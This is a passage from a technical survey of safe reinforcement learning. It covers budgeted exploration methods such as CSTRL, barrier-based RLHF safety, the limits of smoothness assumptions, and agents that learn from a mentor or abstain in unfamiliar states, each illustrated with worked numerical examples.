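*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to several objectives, such as speed and energy use. The user gives each objective a weight for its importance, and the algorithm, CSTRL, looks for a safe policy with small weighted shortfalls. A shortfall is how far the policy falls below the best that any safe policy could achieve on an objective. Because these best values aren't known in advance, CSTRL runs an extra exploratory policy for each objective in every episode, which must also be safe. A second version explores once and can then compute a policy for any weights without collecting more data.

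To stay within budget, CSTRL draws at random before each episode whether to run the baseline or the new policy. If the new policy's cost could be as high as $C^+$, the budget is $\tau$ and the baseline's cost is $\gamma$, the probability of running the baseline is

$$\psi = \frac{C^+ - \tau}{C^+ - \gamma}$$

whenever $C^+$ exceeds $\tau$. For $C^+ = 4$, $\tau = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the agent runs the baseline in two thirds of such episodes. If more data lower $C^+$ to 2 or less, it no longer needs the baseline.

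In the first episode, the new policy chooses every action at random, and the algorithm assumes the highest possible cost. The table shows how the slack affects what happens next when each episode has ten steps, each step costs at most 1, and the budget is 2. The last two columns give the approximate number of episodes that the bounds require for the same accuracy, relative to a slack of 1.

| Baseline cost | Slack | Chance of a fully random first episode | Episodes, DOPE | Episodes, CSTRL |
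|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 11% | 1 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Li and colleagues describe their result as zero constraint violation for every executed policy. This is correct under their definition of a policy, which includes the random draw. But as with EpsMix, the draw can select a policy that would fail the test by itself. With a baseline cost of 1, the first episode has a one-in-nine chance of being completely random, in which case its cost may be as high as 10.

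If the user knows the baseline but not its cost, CSTRL first runs the baseline repeatedly to measure that cost. With a slack of 1, one constraint, a run of a million episodes and 95% confidence, this phase lasts at most about 14,600 episodes. With a slack of 0.1, the bound is about 1.46 million episodes, which is longer than the whole run. If the user doesn't know a safe policy, a third version finds one by trial and error. Its total violation is "constant" only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the run. With ten steps per episode, 20 states, 4 actions and a slack of 1, the main term in the bound on the length of the search phase is 16 million episodes, and no episode in that phase has to be safe.

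### A barrier that slows the agent near the limit

Instead of mixing two policies, an agent can change one policy in small steps that never cross the limit. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this for systems that learn from human judgements, such as language models. The expected harmlessness $V_{g_i}$ of the answers must stay above a threshold $b_i$ for each of $m$ constraints. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to increase

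$$V_r(\theta) + \eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\big(V_{g_i}(\theta)-b_i\big),$$

where $V_r$ is the expected helpfulness and $\eta$ is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as a margin $V_{g_i}-b_i$ approaches zero, so it acts as a barrier that pushes the policy away from the threshold.

Evaluators give the algorithm yes-or-no judgements and comparisons instead of numerical scores. They first judge whether individual answers are harmless enough, and the algorithm uses the share of positive judgements to make a cautious estimate of each margin. It then alters the parameters slightly in random directions. Evaluators compare answers from the altered and unaltered policies, and these comparisons show which direction improves helpfulness or harmlessness. The term "zeroth-order" refers to using comparisons instead of computed derivatives. Finally, the algorithm takes a step short enough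 that no margin can shrink by more than half.

A margin of 0.4 thus stays at 0.2 or more after one step. The proof also shows that the barrier keeps repeated halving from taking any margin below $c\eta$. The altered policies stay within the limits too, which matters because people read their answers. But the constant $c$ shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. Even in the most favourable case, it is about 0.08 for one constraint and 0.00001 for three.

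In a test with six states and three constraints, none of the new method's policies broke a limit. A standard method for constrained problems broke a limit in about two thirds of its iterations, though it obtained more reward. The second test adjusted eight parameters attached to a language model with three billion parameters. The new method raised the average helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, and its estimated safety margin stayed positive throughout. The standard method reached 2.94 but was over the limit 43.5% of the time. All judgements came from simulated evaluators. Assuming one harmlessness constraint, the stated batch sizes amount to about 157 million judgements per run, far too many to collect from people. In theory, halving the error takes roughly 256 times as many judgements. The constraint applies to average harmlessness, so a policy within the limit can still give some harmful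 answers.

### When the smoothness constant or the model is wrong

SafeMDP can certify unsafe states if the constant $L$ is set too small. Suppose the safety values in the row of cells are actually 3.2 for A, 1.2 for B and −0.8 for C, so they fall by 2 per metre, but the designer has set $L = 1$. A lower bound of 3 on A then certifies B, C and D. The robot moves to B and then to C, which is unsafe. The measurements at A and B differ by about 2 over one metre, which already contradicts $L = 1$, but SafeMDP doesn't check for this.

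Overestimating the Lipschitz constant $L$ is safe but may prevent all exploration. With $L = 4$, a lower bound of 3 on A is not enough to certify any other cell as safe. Choosing a good value requires knowledge of the terrain. For the Mars test, Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and satisfactory exploration.

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, face the same choice with unknown, randomly disturbed systems. Their algorithm tries a new control only if it is very likely to keep the system in the safe region and bring it to a state where a reset is possible. To estimate these probabilities cautiously, the algorithm needs an upper limit on how irregular they can be. Brogat-Motte and colleagues recommend overestimating this limit when it is unknown, which slows exploration, and they leave estimating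 it from data to future work.

Another limitation is that their definition of safety only requires a high probability of being in the safe region at each moment, which is weaker than requiring a high probability of never leaving it. A drone that spends one randomly chosen step of every 100-step flight in a forbidden zone is safe with probability 99% at each step, even though it enters the zone on every flight. The two conditions are equivalent if the system can never return after leaving the safe region, as in a crash.

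ActSafe's safety theorem requires the true dynamics to be among the plausible models, but in the camera experiments, the plausible models are just the few neural networks that the agent has trained. If all of them fail to predict the same danger, the worst case among them does not include it either.

### Safe regions with no safe way in

An agent that only takes certified steps cannot cross a dangerous gap, even if the far side is safe. Prajapat and colleagues state this limit explicitly. Suppose a car has a certified policy for passing an obstacle on the left, but the best route is on the right. If the policies between the two steer closer to the obstacle and some of them hit it, the car cannot safely switch sides through gradual policy changes. The theorem therefore covers only policies that a continuous series of safe policies connects to the starting set. Collecting more data does not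 remove this limit, but adding a second certified starting policy that passes on the right would let the agent explore that side.

ASE can jump over such a gap if the agent has practised the jump, but it still excludes safe islands, which are regions where the agent would be unharmed but from which it might be unable to return. Like Moldovan and Abbeel's condition, ASE would keep a robot from crossing a one-way bridge to a better depot.

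Limits on expected cost do not divide the safe policies into separate groups. If passing on the left and passing on the right both meet the limit, so does tossing a coin at the start of the episode to choose between them. Li and colleagues use this fact, which explains why CSTRL can try a policy that is nothing like the baseline. To try such a policy, the agent accepts a small chance of a high-cost episode.

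### A way back or a budget

SafeMDP and ASE require a certified way back, whereas DOPE and CSTRL limit only the average cost. ASE therefore forbids the delivery robot from taking the shortcut, because it would have a 2% chance of never returning. Under DOPE, if a fall has a cost of 1, the robot could eventually take the shortcut on half its trips with a budget of 0.01 per trip, and on every trip with a budget of 0.05, as it could under SOOPER.

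The budget also allows falls while the robot is learning. The baseline never leads to a fall, so CSTRL could try an unknown route on the first trip with probability 5%, even if that route always ended in the pit. ActSafe, DOPE and CSTRL put no condition on the robot's state after a fall, because the next episode begins at the start state.

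## Learning with a mentor when no safe policy is known

ActSafe, DOPE and CSTRL start from a safe policy and reset after every episode. An agent with neither a safe policy nor resets faces the Heaven or Hell problem from its first step, so it has to learn what is dangerous from another source. One such source is a mentor, a person or program that can tell the agent which action it would take in the agent's current state. Each answer takes the mentor's time, so the agent should ask less often as it learns.

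The help also has to come before the mistake. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a robot learns to recognise states from which it cannot continue, such as when it has pushed an object out of reach, and then asks a person for a reset. This works only if a person can undo the damage. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) uses no mentor, but its algorithms require prior knowledge of which states each action can lead to. This knowledge is enough to identify irreversible actions, but not to determine which of them lead to good states.

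Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, left open whether an agent could learn in a single run with irreversible actions while both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than time. Plaut and colleagues proved the next year that it can, under certain assumptions. Their agent starts without data and never gets a reset. Its states are points in an $n$-dimensional space, with coordinates such as position and speed, so it may never see the same state twice. It learns only from the mentor's answers and makes no use of rewards. Its regret is

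$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t)\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $s^m_t$ is the state the mentor would have reached by acting alone from the same start. If the mentor would have gone to heaven and the agent goes to hell, the agent loses 1 on every later step.

### Transferring an answer to a similar state

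The agent can use an old answer in a new state if the two states are similar enough. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding an irreparable error when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Local generalization is the assumption that, for some constant $L$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\big|\,\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\,\big| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

One term describes what happens in $s$ if the agent takes the action that the mentor recommends for $s$, and the other describes what happens in $s$ if it takes the action that the mentor recommended for $s'$. Suppose a mentor told a drone to cross a bay when the wind was 20 km/h, and the wind is now 22 km/h. If $L$ is 0.001 per km/h, crossing now is at most 0.2 percentage points riskier than what the mentor would do.

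The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it must be able to measure how far it is from the nearest relevant state. Plaut and colleagues allow it to measure this distance using any description of the situation. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly for spots over 3 mm on an X-ray, a good description would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart.

To bound the reward as well as the risk, Plaut and colleagues make the same assumption about where actions lead. The effects of the two recommended actions in $s$ may differ by at most $L\lVert s-s'\rVert$ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. This condition is demanding, as a car approaching a wall shows. If the car brakes instead of driving on, its next speed is certain to differ, so the total variation is 1. If the mentor brakes at 45.0 m from the wall and drives on at 45.1 m, $L$ must be at least 10 per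 metre. If the car can be at any distance in between, no finite $L$ is large enough. The assumption therefore suits tasks with a gap between states where the mentor acts differently, or tasks where both actions have nearly the same effect near the point where the mentor switches.

### Acting alone in familiar states

At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It predicts the mentor's answer by drawing on a weighted set of candidate policies.
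2. It finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor gave that same answer.
3. If this state is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks, does what the mentor recommends, and stores the state and the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action.

On a small random share $k/T$ of steps, the agent also asks the mentor to check its prediction, and lowers the weights of the candidates that were wrong. Whether a state counts as familiar depends on the action the agent predicts. If the mentor said "wait" in a nearby state and the agent now predicts "cross", the agent has to ask.

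The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one:

- **From constant to occasional answers.** A standard algorithm that learned the correct answer after every step would make only about $d\log T$ mistakes, where $d$ measures how varied the candidate policies are. If the agent checks only on a share $k/T$ of steps, the bound on mistakes is $T/k$ times as large.
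- **From mistakes to risk.** The agent acts on a wrong prediction only if the mentor gave the same answer within a distance $\varepsilon$. Each mistake therefore adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk.
- **From risk to reward.** Let $R$ be the total added risk. At any step, the agent's chance of being in any given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most $R$. Even if the agent earns nothing when it is in the wrong place, this costs at most $TR$ over the whole run.

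Plaut and colleagues choose $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Apart from logarithms and factors for $L$, for the candidate policies and for the size of the region the agent visits, both the regret and the number of questions are then at most of the order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}} .$$

With one state variable and a run of 10,000 steps, this amounts to about 10 mistakes that each add 0.01 to the risk, if we ignore the other factors. In a run of 100 million steps, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, but each adds only 0.0001. The total added risk falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks.

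The agent asks the mentor less often over time because a limited region can hold only a limited number of states that are all more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Once the agent has asked in enough of them, most new states are within $\varepsilon$ of one where it has already asked. A longer run uses a smaller $\varepsilon$ and needs more questions, but their number grows more slowly than the length of the run. The bound on questions also contains the $n$-th power of the distance between the two most distant states visited, so an agent that keeps moving into new territory may have to keep asking.

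Extra state variables greatly increase the number of states needed, for the same reason. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the number of states needed to cover a line, but multiplies it by 4,096 in 12 dimensions, the number of variables in García and Fernández's helicopter task. The table again excludes all other factors.

| State variables | Growth of both bounds | Length of run at which the agent asks on 10% of steps |
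|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{3/4}$ | 10,000 steps |
| 2 | $T^{5/6}$ | 1 million steps |
| 5 | $T^{11/12}$ | $10^{12}$ steps |
| 12 | $T^{25/26}$ | $10^{26}$ steps |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear for large $n$. They suggest giving the agent an initial dataset so it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

### Why the mentor's policy must be simple

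Local generalization alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than time, even if the mentor never causes one. In their construction, the states lie on a line of length 1 divided into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and an answer in one section gives no information about any other.

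Suppose there are 10,000 sections, $L = 1$, and the run lasts a million steps. The wrong action carries a risk of at most 0.005%, and 0.0025% on average. An agent that guesses in every section is wrong about half the time, so its chance of getting through the run is about $e^{-12.5}$, or four in a million, and asking the mentor in a few hundred sections would barely help.

The positive results therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For two actions, one measure of simplicity is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of states for which the class contains a policy for every combination of actions. The class of rules "brake below a certain distance" has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold produces "brake" at the farther of two distances and "drive on" at the nearer. The proof for finite $d$ also requires that chance spreads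 the states out somewhat. Assuming a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure, removes this condition but excludes even thresholds on a line.

Searching such a class can still take too much computation. The algorithm replaces the class with a finite set of representative policies. The known upper bound on the size of this set is about $10^{38}$ for $d = 5$ and a million steps. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

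### Average risk and total risk

Sublinear regret is too weak a standard for irreparable errors, because the total risk can approach certainty even if the average risk per step goes to zero. If an agent that has made no such error so far has a $1/t$ chance of making one at each step $t$, starting from step 2, it will eventually make one with probability 1. If the chance is $1/t^2$ instead, that probability is only $1/2$.

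| Steps | Average risk, $1/t$ | Chance of survival, $1/t$ | Average risk, $1/t^2$ | Chance of survival, $1/t^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 10% | 6.1% | 55% |
| 100 | 4.2% | 1% | 0.64% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.65% | 0.1% | 0.064% | 50.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0013% | 0.0001% | 0.00006% | 50% |

The average risk goes to zero whether the risk at step $t$ is $1/t$ or $1/t^2$, but the chances of survival differ. Counting from $t=2$, an agent with a risk of $1/t$ has a chance of exactly $1/T$ of surviving through step $T$, so it is eventually lost. With a risk of $1/t^2$, it has an even chance of surviving forever.

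Early supervision also helps only in the second case. If a perfectly safe mentor makes every decision before step 100, an agent whose risk at step $t$ is $1/t^2$ has a 99% chance of surviving forever, while an agent whose risk is $1/t$ has only a 1% chance of reaching step 9,900.

Plaut and colleagues require even more than a finite total. Their bound on the total added risk goes to zero as the planned length $T$ of the run grows, which is possible because the agent knows $T$ and sets $\varepsilon$ and $k$ accordingly. They say that a standard method, restarting with double the value of $T$, removes the need to know $T$. But an agent that doesn't know how long it will run takes the same early risks whether the run turns out to be short or long, so its total added risk cannot go to zero unless it takes no risk at all.

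### Earlier agents that ask for help

Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor. It considers a finite list of hypotheses, each of which specifies how the environment works and how the mentor acts. The mentor must never take an action that lowers the best long-run reward still attainable, and in every state it must have at least some minimum probability of taking the best action. The agent repeatedly samples a hypothesis from its current belief and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action only if the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise, it lets the mentor act.

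Suppose a mentor sends the delivery robot along the main road, which earns 8, on 95% of trips and along the riverside route, which earns 9, on the other 5%. The mentor never uses the shortcut with the pit and averages 8.05 per trip. Kosoy's agent can learn that both of the mentor's routes are safe and that the riverside route is better, and then earn 9 every time. It would not try the shortcut while it still considered a hypothesis under which the mentor avoids that route. Plaut and colleagues' agent does not use rewards, so it cannot look for such an improvement.

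In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), Maillard, Mann and colleagues have the learner request rollouts, which are trial runs of a policy it specifies. The learner can test its own plans this way, but this requires a simulator or a spare system in which a bad plan can fail. Plaut, Zhu and Russell object that the paper's bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret and the number of rollouts grow in proportion to time.

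*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) assumes much less about the environment, which may depend on the whole history. The agent considers a finite or countably infinite set of world models. It takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches $\beta$, and plans for the worst of them. It defers to the mentor if it estimates that the mentor could do sufficiently better, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

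This pessimism makes the agent avoid events that have never happened before, even if no designer thought to list them. For a given event, the set of models includes a "twin" of the true world that is identical until the event occurs and gives no reward afterwards, so no earlier observation can distinguish the two. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the models the agent plans for, and the agent either avoids the event or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most $(1-\beta)/w$, where $w$ is the twin's initial probability. If $w$ is 0.00001, a $\beta$ of 0.9999995 gives a bound of 5%.

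The theorem applies to good and bad novelties alike, so the agent would also be discouraged from crossing a bridge to a better depot for the first time. The theorem gives no protection once the event has happened, for example because the mentor caused it, and it covers only events simple enough to recognise. For most realistic sets of models, the agent also needs far too much computation.

| Method | States or hypotheses | Guarantee |
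|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Finitely many states and $N$ hypotheses | Over about $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, regret of order $h^{3/4}$ and about $h^{1/4}$ delegations |
| Maillard and colleagues | Finitely many states | Regret of order $\sqrt T$ with about $\log T$ rollout steps, for a large class of MDPs |
| Cohen and Hutter | Countably many world models | At least the mentor's value in the limit, with no rate |
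| Plaut and colleagues | Infinitely many states in $n$ dimensions | Regret and questions of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |

Kosoy states the bound in terms of the number of hypotheses, $N$, and leaves a version based on states to future work, although Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as linear in the number of states. The worst-case bound contains a factor of $N^{3/2}$, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. With that many hypotheses, the bound guarantees nothing until $h$ exceeds about a trillion steps, even without its other factors.

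Cohen and Hutter's comparison with the mentor, like asymptotic optimality, starts from the agent's current position, so it does not penalize the agent for falling into a pit. Only their result about unprecedented events penalizes such a fall.

### Abstaining when nobody can answer

Liaw and Plaut point out that it may be impractical to give every deployed system a human supervisor. Their agent has to decide by itself whether to follow an existing policy or abstain. The policy works well in at least one familiar situation. The reward for acting changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that situation, so a single attempt close enough to it can do only limited damage.

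The algorithm marks out a trusted region of radius $\ln T$, which is about 13.8 for a run of a million steps, and divides it into small boxes. Outside the region, the agent always abstains. Inside, it acts in each box until the recorded rewards show with high confidence that acting there does harm. The expected regret is at most of the order

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\cdot\Pr(\text{distance} \ge \ln T),$$

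ignoring factors for $L$ and the noise. The second term is the reward the agent may forgo by abstaining outside the region. For any fixed distribution of situations, the probability in it goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the regret is sublinear.

Caution no longer helps if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose $L = 1$ and the agent faces 1,000 situations, all 1,000 units from the familiar one. In one world, acting always earns 1. In another, it always loses 999. An agent that never acts forgoes 1,000 in the first world, and an agent that acts even once loses at least 999 in the second. The agent cannot learn which world it is in by abstaining. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when the distance grows with $T$ in this way.

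Abstaining also has to be harmless. A drone can stay on the ground in a storm, but once it is in the air, doing nothing is risky. The model leaves out this problem because it treats situations as separate. The trusted region also grows with $T$, so the agent accepts larger single losses in a longer run, which may be reasonable when the losses are financial but not when they are injuries.

### What the mentor has to get right

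These models assume that the state does not change until the mentor has answered, but a car keeps moving. At 20 m/s, it travels 40 m in the two seconds a mentor takes to answer, and it needs another 40 m to stop on the wet road. It therefore has to query the mentor at least 80 m from the wall. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues queries the mentor when the current state is unfamiliar, which may be too late. To wait safely for an answer, the car would already need to know a safe action.

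The agent may also ask for help in a state the mentor would never have reached. An experienced driver who has always avoided skids may give poor advice to someone whose car is already skidding. Kosoy rules this out by requiring the mentor to act sensibly in every state, so the mentor must know how to recover wherever recovery is possible. Plaut and colleagues do not need this assumption because their proof allows for the loss of all later reward after a harmful mistake. Their guarantee comes entirely from making such mistakes rare and does not cover recovery.

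If the agent measures similarity incorrectly, it may not ask the mentor for help when it should. Suppose the mentor once told the car to drive on when it was 105 m from a wall on a wet road. The car is now 105 m from a wall on ice, but its sensors do not detect the ice, so the two states look identical and it drives on without asking. Half a second later it is 95 m from the wall and can no longer stop, because stopping on ice takes 100 m. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent observes its state completely and measures distances between states perfectly. They compare perfect distance measurement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem.

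Their theorem also assumes a mentor with one fixed policy, so it doesn't cover a person who answers differently when tired. Zero regret means only that the agent does as well as the mentor. If the mentor takes the delivery robot's shortcut on every trip, an agent that copies the mentor perfectly has zero regret and an 87% chance of being in the pit after 100 trips. For any high-stakes use, Plaut, Zhu and Russell want a mentor who is almost always safe, and they suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application.
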